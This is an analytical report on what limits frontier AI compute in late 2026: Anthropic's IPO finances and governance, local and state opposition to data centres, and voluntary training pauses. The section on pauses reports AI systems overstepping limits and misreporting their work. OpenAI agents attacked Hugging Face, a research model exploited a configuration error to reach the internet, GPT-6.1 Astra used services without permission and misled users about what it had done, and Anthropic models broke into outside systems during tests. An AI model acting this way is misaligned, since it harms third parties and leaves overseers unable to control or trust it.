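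| Staff can sell their shares | Unclear: shares attract new researchers, but established ones can afford to leave |

### What Anthropic's listing can buy

Anthropic and some existing shareholders sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, including 147 million extra shares that the banks running the sale had an option to buy. Anthropic (2026) reports that it sold 1.103 billion of the shares itself, for $91.6 billion before fees. Seven business partners, including Nvidia, Google and Microsoft, paid another $26 billion for shares at the same price.

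Epoch AI's figure of nearly $10 billion for Anthropic's compute bill in the third quarter of 2026 fits the company's accounts, in which revenue of $16.96 billion was 1.72 times these costs. At a flat $10 billion a quarter, the $91.6 billion would last nine quarters. If the bill keeps growing fourfold a year, or by a factor of √2 each quarter, the total spent over the next n quarters, in billions of dollars, will be:

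10 × √2 × (2^(n/2) − 1) / (√2 − 1)

This reaches $91.6 billion after 3.8 quarters, or about eleven months. The table also includes a case based on the $70.7 billion that Anthropic must pay in the year to September 2027 under its existing commitments.

| Compute spending after September 2026 | Public offering alone | With the partners' $26 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Flat at $10 billion a quarter | 27 months | 35 months |
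| $70.7 billion a year | 16 months | 20 months |
| Fourfold growth each year | 11 months | 13 months |

These figures ignore revenue, which has recently exceeded compute spending, so the money should last longer than shown. Still, a record IPO adds little to a budget that grows fourfold a year. The partners' $26 billion is more than two and a half times what Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter, but in the last row it covers less than two months.

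Money probably wasn't the main limit on Anthropic's research, since the company already had more than $130 billion in the summer and was still short of compute. According to Tom's Hardware, it buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so most of what it orders with the new money would arrive from late 2027 onwards. Until then it can rent short-term capacity at higher prices. The listing's larger effect may be to make Anthropic willing to order more, because bigger savings make it easier to survive the overbuying that Amodei warned about.

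A listed company can also sell more shares within days. Meta was aiming in the autumn of 2026 to raise up to $95 billion in its largest share sale, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026). If investors value Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, raising $50 billion this way reduces its existing owners' stake by about 3%. At half that valuation, it reduces their stake by about 6%.

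Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed that day at $97.17. Five days after the debut they fell below $83, as Dina reports in *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time* (2026). Anthropic keeps the money it raised, but at a lower share price it would have to sell more shares to raise the same amount again. Index funds, which hold shares in every company in a given index, buy regardless of price and could buy up to 30% of the shares on offer by the end of the year.

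### The cost of showing a profit

Under accounting rules, companies usually record research spending as an expense in the quarter when it happens, but spread the cost of a data centre over several years. A company that cuts research therefore immediately looks more profitable, and the harm shows up later.

Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. If two-thirds of its compute went to research, as in the first half of the year, research compute cost about $6.5 billion. Assuming Anthropic could have bought less, it would have broken even by cutting research compute by 9%. By the delay formula, at fourfold annual growth, that cut would have set research back by a little over three weeks. Reaching an operating margin of 30%, which is common among large software companies, would have required an 87% cut and delayed research by about eighteen months.

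Anthropic can't cancel most of its contracts, but it could move chips from research to customers. At the first half's return of about $5.50 per dollar of compute, moving about $100 million of compute, less than 2% of what research used, would have eliminated the loss. Anthropic would probably have had to move more than that, because additional customers may pay less than the average. Still, it could satisfy shareholders who only wanted it to break even with a very small cut to research, but it might have to give up most of its experiments to satisfy those who wanted an ordinary software company's profits.

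So far Anthropic has been willing to give up profit for compute. It went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) links the loss to purchases of short-term capacity. The third quarter was the last full one before the listing, when a profit would have looked especially good, so the loss is decent evidence that Anthropic's managers weren't putting the next quarterly results first. It is weaker evidence about research spending, because Anthropic buys short-term compute when customers want more than it can supply.

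Regular accounts also help lenders judge whether a developer can pay. National Law Review found that Anthropic left the table of its contractual obligations blank in its first confidential filing, five confidential amendments and its first public filing, and filled it in only on 2 November. But the accounts don't list research compute separately, so outsiders have to estimate it. Shareholders who think Anthropic spends too much on experiments will find it hard to show how much it spends on them, and are more likely to press for lower spending overall.

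### What the prospectus tells investors about research

In a prospectus, a company describes itself to people who might buy its shares. Under American law, investors can sue if the prospectus is misleading about something important, even if the mistake was honest. Anthropic therefore has good reason to describe every danger and promise little about its plans, which affects how to read the document. According to Mint, it has about 94 pages of risk factors. Lawsuits probably won't take much money from research.

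Those plans centre on automating AI research. Mowshowitz reads "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, as Anthropic's core business plan, and notes that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Anthropic also warns that AI-accelerated research may improve its models faster than its safety work can keep up. Shareholders will find it harder to object to heavy research spending later because they were told it was the strategy when they bought the shares.

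Investors who hope that Anthropic will slow down will find less encouragement in the prospectus. Amodei had written in September that developers must improve their models more slowly. But Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the only step Anthropic will take alone is to admit outside evaluators. Anthropic told investors in an earlier draft that it needed a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models to stay competitive, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* (2026).

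Anthropic has accepted some delays, though. *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that the company delayed the initial training of an advanced model by more than a month to protect its technology against theft. Anthropic also suspended some higher-risk training after its models broke into outside companies' systems during tests. It made both decisions before it had public shareholders, so we can't tell from them how it will act when a delay also hurts its share price.

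### What investors have asked since the debut

Anthropic's first quarter-end since the listing is 31 December, so it hasn't yet had to defend a full quarter's research spending to public shareholders. Their early questions are mostly about growth. At around $87 a share, investors were paying about 40 times the past year's sales, and The Korea Times' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026) describes doubts that Anthropic can sustain that price. Others ask whether it can keep growing so fast when customers could use free models instead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*. Phillips (2026), in *Anthropic is public, now comes the hard part*, expects shareholders to watch how soon the company can do without new money from investors and suppliers.

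None of this is a demand for less research. One analyst worried instead that a slowdown in data centre construction would hold back Anthropic's development. That worry makes sense because anyone paying 40 times sales is betting on years of growth, which depends on better models.

The same high share price could put research budgets at risk if growth disappoints. Anthropic's revenue grew 144% from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, but only 47% from the second to the third. If slower growth convinces investors that the next model won't bring in much more revenue, they will start to value the company on its profits, and research compute is the largest cost it can cut to increase those profits.

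### Who can overrule the founders

Shareholders who want less research will have few ways to get it. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out who has which votes.

| Holder | Voting power |
|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board |
| The seven founders, jointly | 50.1% of votes on matters put to shareholders generally, including the other directors |
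| Public shareholders | One vote per share, within the remaining 49.9% |
| Strategic business partners | Generally none |
| Other employees | Votes on a few specific matters |

The Trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and are supposed to protect its mission. The founders decide by majority how to cast their joint vote. An investment fund that bought every share on the market still could not elect a director against the wishes of the founders and the Trust. Mowshowitz finds that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, so its position is weaker than it appears in the table.

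Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against those of other people the company affects and against its stated mission, the responsible development of advanced AI. Shareholders can sue over how directors strike that balance, but Delaware law gives directors wide discretion if they are well informed and have no conflict of interest.

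All of this protects the managers' freedom to choose. Directors who wanted to pause training for a year would have the same defence against shareholders as directors who wanted to spend every dollar on experiments.

Voting control can't stop people from selling shares, and the founders lose a lot if selling lowers the price. Each founder holds more than 200 million shares, so every $10 drop in the share price costs each of them over $2 billion, though they have pledged to give 80% of their stakes to charity. Lenders can also apply pressure without votes, by refusing the next loan or charging more for it, and so can the companies that guarantee Anthropic's debts.

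The founders also can't make employees stay. Holders of up to 303 million shares may be able to sell them from 15 December, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's Valuation Leaves High Bar For Future Growth, Analyst Says*. At $83 each, those shares are worth $25 billion. A researcher who can sell has less reason to stay for the money. If the price keeps falling, Anthropic would have to give employees more shares or more cash to match rivals' offers, and paying more cash would leave less for compute.

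When a company's share price falls, a founder with a majority of the votes can give way to investors on total spending but protect the research he cares about, as Mark Zuckerberg did at Meta. Meta's shares lost almost two-thirds of their value in 2022, partly because investors disliked his spending on virtual reality. The company dismissed 11,000 people and lowered its planned capital expenditure for 2023. But the operating loss of its virtual reality division, which is mostly the cost of developing new technology, grew from $13.7 billion in 2022 to $16.1 billion in 2023.

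### Other AI developers and the stock market

SpaceX's shares fell below their offer price within about a month of its listing. By Anthropic's debut they were 14% below their first-day close, according to *Anthropic Just Finished Its First Day as a Public Company* (Phillips, 2026). SpaceX still arranged a $40 billion deal with the investment firm Apollo to lease AI chips and servers, so the fall in its share price did not stop it from getting compute.

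However, SpaceXAI also rents compute to Anthropic, which will pay it about $3.1 billion a month once Anthropic has the full capacity it agreed to rent. Shareholders may well prefer that income to uncertain research by an AI unit that trails its main rivals in compute. But a private company in the same position might make the same choice, so the deal is weak evidence that a stock market listing diverts compute from research.

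MiniMax and Z.ai spent most of their compute budgets on research before they listed in Hong Kong. Their listings show that public investors will buy shares in developers whose research costs far exceed their sales. The published figures stop before the listings, so they can't show whether shareholders have since changed how much of the compute budget goes to research.

OpenAI filed confidentially for its own listing, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, then announced that it wouldn't go public in 2026. Tom's Hardware places the decision in the context of widespread doubts about an AI bubble, and many other companies have also moved their listings to 2027. OpenAI doesn't have to publish quarterly accounts for now, but it has more use than Anthropic for the money a listing would raise, because its losses are much larger. Investors still judge OpenAI while it is private. In April, Axios' *AI's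 compute wars* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI's heavy spending on compute was reducing demand for its shares.

Alphabet and Meta, which have been public for well over a decade, kept investing heavily in AI through the autumn sell-off, and so did Microsoft and Amazon. All four have large, profitable businesses that can pay for AI. This is a more likely reason than founder control, because founders hold a majority of the votes at Alphabet and Meta but not at Microsoft or Amazon. Anthropic has no other business to protect its research budget, because its only income comes from its models.

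### What studies of other industries found

Companies that list usually differ from those that stay private, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of listing. Shai Bernstein's *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015) addresses this by studying only American companies that had filed for an IPO between 1985 and 2003. About 1,500 of them listed and about 300 withdrew. Companies tend to withdraw when the Nasdaq falls in the two months after they file, and such a fall should have little to do with how inventive a particular company is years later. Bernstein used these market movements to separate the effect of listing from the differences between the companies.

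He found that going public reduced the quality of a company's patents by about 40%, measured by how often later patents cited them. The number of patents didn't clearly change. Many inventors left, and those who stayed produced less influential work. But the listed companies also hired new inventors and bought inventions from outside.

The finding about departures applies most easily to Anthropic, since its experienced researchers will soon be able to sell shares worth a great deal. The rest is harder to apply because most of the companies were tiny by comparison, and AI developers' most important discoveries often never become patents. Bernstein's result is also more about the kind of research companies do than how much they spend on it. A listed developer could keep increasing its research compute while using more of it for low-risk improvements to existing products.

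The autumn of 2026 looks a little like Bernstein's experiment, because Anthropic went ahead with its listing in a falling market while OpenAI waited. But comparing the two in a few years would give only weak evidence of how a listing affects research, since they are a single pair of companies and already differed in their losses, customers and models.

*Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (2015), by John Asker, Joan Farre-Mensa and Alexander Ljungqvist, looks for short-termism more directly by comparing listed American companies with private ones of similar size in the same industries between 2001 and 2011. The private companies invested 6.8% of their total assets a year, and the listed ones 3.7%. Private companies also responded more strongly when investment opportunities improved. The difference was greatest in industries where share prices react most to news about earnings,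 as one would expect if managers hold back investment to protect the next results.

This study measures investment in fixed assets such as buildings and machines, not research, so it applies better to the companies that build data centres than to Anthropic, which rents most of its compute. Alphabet's record one-day fall suggests that shares in the data-centre industry now react strongly to such news. If those companies invest less, developers will face a shortage of compute to rent, whether or not the developers are listed. The comparison also depends on private companies facing less pressure from investors, because most have only a few owners, who often run the business. Anthropic depended heavily on outside investors before it listed, so it had less independence to lose.

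A third study gives a reason to expect the opposite effect. In *Financial Dependence and Innovation* (2017), Viral Acharya and Zhaoxia Xu matched listed companies with similar private ones and compared their patents. They sorted industries by the share of investment that companies can't fund from their own cash flow. Listed companies had more patents than private ones in industries that rely on outside money, and their patents were better cited and more original. They had no significant advantage in industries where companies can fund their own investment.

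Frontier AI depends on outside money about as heavily as any industry could, so this study is the most encouraging of the three for research compute. But the benefit should be larger for OpenAI, which loses more than it earns, than for Anthropic, which Mowshowitz reports had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. A listing also helps research most when private funding has run out, which had not happened to Anthropic. Private investors have given AI developers far larger sums than private companies could raise in the years these studies cover.

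None of the studies covers companies that sell little except their latest research. At a drug or car company, a cut in research may not reduce sales for many years, and the managers and shareholders responsible may be gone by then. An AI developer would see the effect much sooner. Mowshowitz partly blames Anthropic's slower third quarter on models that users liked less than OpenAI's Astra. If a weaker model can hurt sales within months, even an impatient shareholder has reason to pay for the next one.

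That argument protects research that will improve the next model or two, but it does much less to protect experiments that may take years to produce returns, or safety research, which may never increase sales. Anthropic told investors that the returns on its safety spending are unclear and that safety work competes with model development for compute. In a sample week in July, 6% of the compute for its AI research went to safety. Under pressure for quicker returns, Anthropic could move compute from this kind of work to the next model without changing its total research compute.

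## Local and state opposition to data centres

A developer with money, chips and a source of electricity still needs permission to build a data centre. In the United States it usually needs several approvals, and opponents can block the project by getting any one of them refused.

| Who decides | What they can do | Recent example |
|---|---|---|
| Planning commissions and elected councils | Refuse to rezone land or grant an exception | Officials turned down a Google site that the local school district wanted |
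| Local voters | Pass bans and size limits | Urbana and Hubbard, Ohio, banned data centres |
| Utilities and their state regulators | Set the price and terms of a connection | Texas drafted a standard contract for large users |
| Grid operators | Stop studying or approving connections | ERCOT did both in August 2026 |
| State environmental agencies | Withhold permits for air pollution and construction runoff | Texas did so from September to November |
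| Governors and legislatures | Order agencies to stop, or impose a moratorium (a temporary ban) | New York paused new hyperscale (very large) sites |
| Courts | Overturn a refusal or a ban | Hill County, Texas, dropped its ban after a developer sued |

The local decision usually comes first. Farmland is rarely zoned for data centres, so the developer asks for new zoning or an exception, and officials vote after a public hearing. A refusal may not last. Residents of Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data centre, and construction began weeks later, according to Fortune (2026). TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* (2026) reports that developers have also started to sue.

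### What opponents object to

Electricity bills are among the most common complaints. Utilities often spread the cost of new lines and power plants over all their customers, so households can end up paying for equipment needed for a data centre. In Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026), an organiser in northern Florida said that voters brought up utility bills and data centres almost every time he knocked on doors. The complaint has some basis, since capacity prices in PJM have risen sharply, though slow grid connections explain much of that rise.

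People also object to noise, water use, loss of farmland and exhaust from gas turbines. Capital B traces much of the national movement to Memphis, where Black-led groups fought pollution from xAI's site.

The promised jobs are often few. At OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, representatives of Oracle, the cloud company behind the project, have spoken of 1,000 long-term jobs, while the Texas Tribune put the number of people needed to run the campus at about 100. The city should collect about $30 million a year even after a tax break, but rents there have risen by nearly 50% (Kern, 2026, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*).

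Some of the opposition is to AI itself. *The data center backlash and the economic politics of AI* separates material complaints from symbolic ones, in which the data centre represents a future shaped by AI. Brookings connects the backlash to distrust of the few companies that control the technology. Developers can address some material complaints by paying for a power line or quieter fans, but they have little to offer people who object to AI.

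Public opposition to nearby data centres has grown quickly. In an August 2026 poll for Heatmap, an energy news outlet, 75% of Americans said they would oppose a data centre near their home. A year earlier they had been roughly split, Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) reports. Polls that asked different questions found smaller majorities. Six in ten adults told the Pew Research Center that they wouldn't be comfortable with a new data centre in their area, and 55% of Ohioans opposed one in their community, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026).

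### Counting cancelled projects

At least 20 data centre projects were cancelled because of local opposition in the first quarter of 2026, and $85 billion worth over three years, according to a June 2026 article in The Economist cited by Cunningham and colleagues. The figures probably come from Heatmap's data service, Heatmap Pro. Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026) reports that Heatmap Pro had counted two cancellations in 2023, six in 2024 and 25 in 2025.

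Heatmap Pro surveys public officials and searches regulatory filings and local news. In October it put cancelled data centre investment at $260 billion for the first nine months of 2026, up from $85 billion. The rise partly reflects better data, because the new total comes from a new survey of financial records. Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) calls even the new total an undercount, because only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment.

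Two other trackers use different definitions. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) includes projects that opponents only delayed. The climate company Relae counts projects stopped by community opposition, according to *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026). *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) gives the value of those projects.

| Tracker | Period | What it counts | Projects | Value |
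|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | 2025 | blocked or delayed | 48 | $156 billion |
| Data Center Watch | first quarter of 2026 | blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion |
| Heatmap | third quarter of 2026 | cancelled | not given | $130 billion |
| Relae | third quarter of 2026 | stopped | 16 | $64 billion |

Heatmap's figure for the third quarter is twice Relae's, so the level is uncertain, but both show a steep rise. Relae counted seven stopped projects in the same quarter of 2025.

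Heatmap's $260 billion is nearly a third of the $800 billion or more that the largest technology companies expect to invest this year, but this comparison overstates the damage because a project's cost may be spread over several years of construction. Some of the cancelled projects would also have failed without any protest. About half of the projects that met local backlash in 2026 were cancelled, but developers also abandon most of their grid connection requests. Measuring the effect of opposition would require the cancellation rate for similar projects that faced none.

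Power is a better unit for the comparison. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, $260 billion would pay for about 7 gigawatts, or more if the announced sums exclude the cost of chips. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that 38 gigawatts should come online by 2027, and that more than 300 local bans have delayed only three developments, totalling 2.3 gigawatts. Both sets of figures can be right if opponents mostly stop early proposals, which would not have opened for years.

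### The Texas pause

On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott, who had previously welcomed the AI industry, ordered an audit of every data centre waiting to connect to ERCOT's grid. ERCOT responded the same day by pausing Batch Zero, its first joint study of large new power users. It also stopped giving data centres that draw 75 megawatts or more approval to switch on. Its queue had reached 474 gigawatts. Data centres accounted for about 90% of that, roughly three times what they had requested in October 2025.

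According to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections And Calls For Verification* (2026), the order may have spared projects in the about 50 Texas counties outside ERCOT's territory and data centres that generate all their own power. But on 21 September Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to halt data centre permits (National Law Review, *Texas Governor Directs a Halt on Data Center Permitting*, 2026). That threatened off-grid projects too, because gas turbines need air permits.

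The halt was incomplete. Kern cites a report by two campaign groups that the agency mailed preliminary approvals for three gas power projects within days of it, though Abbott's press secretary denied that any permits had gone through. Work also continued at sites that were far along, such as Abilene, where Epoch AI estimates that the last two of eight buildings came online around 1 November.

Abbott lost re-election on 3 November to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had promised an immediate moratorium. The environmental agency resumed issuing permits on 16 November, and the first permit appears to have gone to SpaceX for a $24 billion project at Starbase. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no sign by 28 November that ERCOT had lifted the grid pause. ERCOT's reports are due on 10 December, and regulators plan to discuss them on 17 December. Hinojosa takes office on 19 January and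 has said she will keep projects paused until legislators pass stricter rules.

By early December the grid pause had lasted four months, but most of the affected projects might never have been built anyway. In September ERCOT conditionally placed 204 projects, totalling 66.4 gigawatts, in its top tier, and excluded 373 projects, totalling 302.2 gigawatts, from Batch Zero. If the audit removes speculative requests, the serious projects could eventually connect sooner than they would have in the old queue. A long moratorium under Hinojosa would cancel that benefit.

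### Moratoria and the November elections

Legislators filed more than 300 state bills on data centres in the first six weeks of 2026, and members of both parties proposed statewide moratoria in 14 states. Maine came within one House vote of passing a moratorium, according to Data Center Watch. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, then launched the first statewide moratorium on new hyperscale data centres. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) cites it as part of a shift towards restricting data centres before anyone proposes building one.

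On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured limits in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people. Other trackers give slightly different totals. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* reports that more than three-quarters of voters in Urbana and Hubbard chose an outright ban.

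The measures varied more than most of the press coverage suggested. Many cap a site's power demand, typically at 25 megawatts, or pause approvals for a period such as 180 days. According to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), one Kansas measure imposes a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it. State law often protects projects that are already approved.

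Data centres were also an issue in larger races. In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat after calling his opponent "the face of data centers". In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters considered AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But the question combined AI with data centres, and voters had many other reasons to turn against the president's party. The local measures are clearer evidence, since they dealt with data centres directly and passed almost everywhere.

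### Offers to communities and federal help

Developers can easily afford to pay communities more. In Epoch AI's cost model, the $30 million a year that Abilene expects is about 0.4% of the yearly cost of a gigawatt site. Leaving a finished gigawatt site idle for one month costs its owner as much as 22 years of such payments.

Offering money doesn't always win a community's consent, however. Heatmap reports that the school district that stood to receive revenue from the rejected Google site publicly supported it, and that some officials attacked their colleagues for agreeing. Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to limit the harm to communities, but *Big Tech's Data Center Assumptions Are Unraveling*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that the promises are voluntary and that residents can't check them.

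Special electricity tariffs are easier to enforce. Under the contract that Texas regulators proposed in November, a large user would pay the full cost of its connection equipment and make non-refundable payments towards transmission. It would also pay a minimum bill based on its contracted peak demand, so other customers wouldn't have to pay for a power line if the data centre used less electricity than planned. A 2025 Texas law already requires applicants to prove that they control a site and to accept disconnection in an emergency.

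Tariffs like these address the complaint about bills at a modest cost to developers, but they do nothing about noise or distrust of AI. They also take time to affect bills. President Trump's "ratepayer protection pledge", in which technology companies, governors and utilities promised that data centres would pay their own way, didn't prevent the November defeats.

The federal government has less power over permission to build data centres than over chips. Trump signed an executive order in 2025 that eased federal permitting (O'Donovan, *Memories of deadly winter blackouts haunt the Texas data center boom*). This helps projects that are waiting for a federal permit, but local and state governments control zoning and most utility regulation. Congress could try to override them by law, but members who supported that would have to defend it to voters who had just backed local limits.

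### Lost compute or moved compute

Trackers count a project as cancelled even if its developer builds the same data centre two counties away. A refusal reduces total compute only if the developer can't find another site in time and the chips to fill the refused data centre would have been available.

Suppose local refusals block a fifth of the capacity that the United States would have added in a year. Carnegie Endowment (2026) puts the American share of the world's capacity at almost three-quarters in May 2025. With world compute growing 2.6-fold a year, chips added during the year make up 62% of the stock at the end of it. If developers replace a share m of the blocked capacity on time, the share of world compute lost is:

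c = 0.62 × 0.75 × 0.2 × (1 − m)

| Blocked capacity that developers replace on time | World compute lost | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| All | none | none |
| Half | 5% | 2½ weeks |
| None | 9% | 5 weeks |

Even in the worst case, a single year of refusals would be a small setback. If refusals blocked the same share of the world's new capacity every year, compute would grow about 2.4-fold a year instead of 2.6-fold. After three years, it would be a quarter lower than without the refusals, a delay of nearly four months.

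Sites probably weren't the binding constraint in 2026, so most chips displaced by a refusal should have gone to other sites. Some developers are finding alternatives. SpaceX has its Starbase permit, and Chevron is building an off-grid power plant for Microsoft in Texas. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are looking for sites of 20 to 30 megawatts. Some of these would fit under the new 25-megawatt caps. A 25-megawatt site holds only about 22,000 H100 equivalents, and replacing a gigawatt campus would take 40 such sites, but they could be used to serve customers or run experiments.

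Developers can also build data centres abroad, as OpenAI plans to do in the United Arab Emirates. Gulf governments can offer land and energy without a county vote, but developers who build there depend on the host government and need American approval to export the chips.

Executives warn that if Americans refuse data centres, China will win the AI race. OrissaPost's *Democracy vs. data centers* argues that China's building boom, which met little resistance, hasn't clearly given it a decisive edge. Chinese developers are short of advanced chips, and their experience also suggests that permission to build helps little without chips to install.

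National Law Review cites market commentary that data centres with power and full approval are becoming more valuable, an early sign that developers can't easily replace a refused site. The evidence is thin, and it comes from lawyers who advise the industry. Clearer signs of a real loss of computing capacity would be finished chips in storage, falling chip orders despite strong demand, or new capacity across the country opening well below forecasts.

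Those signs may take years to appear, because many of the data centres that opponents blocked in 2026 would not have opened until 2028 or later. By then the easiest alternative sites may be gone and more states may have moratoria. But the wafer shortage could also be worse by then, in which case the blocked data centres would have lacked chips anyway.

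## Training pauses, regulation and international agreements

A developer with enough chips and power may still hold back its most capable models, either by choice or because a law or an agreement with rivals requires it to. Few of these restraints leave chips idle, because the developer has to pay for the chips anyway and so has good reason to use them for something else.

| Restraint | Effect on compute | Effect on revenue |
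|---|---|---|
| Stopping a training run | Moves to other models, experiments or customers | Lower later, if the next model is late |
| Withholding a finished model | None on training, which is over; customers keep using older models | Lower as soon as customers would have paid for the new model |
| Obeying a law | A cap on chips would reduce it, but a waiting period only moves it | Lower for every developer the law covers |
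| Agreeing with rivals to slow down | Same as for a law | Lower, but no signatory loses customers to another's newer model |

Lost revenue can eventually reduce compute too. That takes a while, because developers order capacity a year or more ahead.

### What developers held back in 2026

| Developer | What it held back | When |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | General release of Mythos | February to June |
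| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for models it planned to release | Two weeks in August |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning tasks | Several weeks in summer |
| Meta | Launch of a Muse model | Disclosed in September |
| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, to 1 October |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October, then cancelled |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next frontier model | November to January, at least six weeks |
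| Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Announced 30 November, no end date |

OpenAI's August pause came after its own AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. If the 59% cut in chips for Astra-class reinforcement learning lasted the full two weeks, OpenAI lost the equivalent of about eight days of this training. Most of the freed chips went to other models.

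The next pause came after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after it stopped. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* adds that internal use of the models resumed the same day. Losing internal use may have hurt OpenAI more than pausing training, since its researchers valued their coding agents highly.

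Together the two pauses delayed OpenAI by at most 25 days. A 25-day delay is equivalent to permanently losing 9% of its compute, according to the delay formula at fourfold annual growth.

GPT-6.1 Astra is a different case, because OpenAI had already used the compute to train the model when it decided not to release it. In tests the model tried to use services without permission and was more likely than its predecessor to mislead users about what it had done, according to Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026). OpenAI may train later models from the same base, in which case it wasted only part of that compute. It also had newer products to sell in the meantime, having released GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna that same month (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied*).

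### How much time Anthropic's delay costs

The longest announced pause in training was Anthropic's delay of pretraining, the first and usually the most expensive stage of making a model. Dario Amodei said the company postponed it to improve security and alignment (how well a model's behaviour fits human intentions), and that no incident had prompted the decision. He will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied by January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved from improving the models' capabilities to working on security and safeguards, and that more than 100 other employees will follow.

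The next model should be less than six weeks late, because smaller-scale research continues in the meantime. Suppose Anthropic's compute keeps growing fourfold a year and its algorithmic efficiency threefold. After six weeks, the same share of its chips provides a third more effective compute. A run that would have taken 100 days then needs 75 to reach the same capability, so it finishes 17 days late instead of 42. The actual delay is probably between those two figures, since the engineers who moved to security are no longer improving algorithms.

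Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, says that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see the day pretraining starts. Its author still believes something was delayed, because the prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month and a false statement there carries legal risk. He also notes that Anthropic kept releasing products, including new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November, ten days before the listing.

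### The argument for slowing together

In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei argued that AI was improving faster than developers could make it safe. A developer that slows down alone gives up its lead to less careful rivals, so each may keep racing even if all of them would prefer a slower pace. He proposed that:

1. Developers give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees.
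2. Democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of AI.
3. The United States seeks safety cooperation with China while keeping its export controls.

The competitive objection to acting alone appears in Anthropic's prospectus, which warns that the company's precautions may make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*.

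Five weeks after filing the prospectus, Anthropic nevertheless adopted a 14-day waiting period on its own, as an experiment. During that period, it does not use a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of future models, with an exemption for safety research. The experiment is a shorter version of a proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which outlined a law that would include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better ones. Under that law, developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days.

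A waiting period costs less time than its length suggests, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If the wait lasts w days and the new model would make research k times as fast as the old one does, the time lost is:

w × (1 − 1/k)

| Research speed with the new model | Lost in a 14-day wait | Lost in a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times the old speed | 3 days | 18 days |
| 3 times | 9 days | 60 days |
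| 10 times | 13 days | 81 days |

The rule would therefore be a small burden while each model is only slightly more useful than the last, and a much larger one if self-improvement became rapid. It would not reduce the compute a developer could use, because the new model could serve customers while the old one kept doing research.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers Anthropic's 14-day rule hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that, once self-improvement takes off, AI would reach the level he fears after six more generations of Claude. On that assumption, Anthropic's rule would provide at most twelve weeks in total, while Amodei's proposed legal minimum would provide up to a year and the 90-day version up to 18 months. Anthropic itself also decides which work counts as safety research, so it could weaken even the 14-day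 rule without technically breaking it.

OpenAI's leaders responded within hours. UA.News reports that Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Unlike a waiting period, which delays the use of a system, such a limit would restrict what developers build. It would also require an agreed way to measure superhuman ability.

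### The case against slowing

The White House regards AI as a race. Its 2025 AI Action Plan argues that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and military advantages, so regulation that slows American companies helps foreign rivals. President Trump said in September 2026 that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

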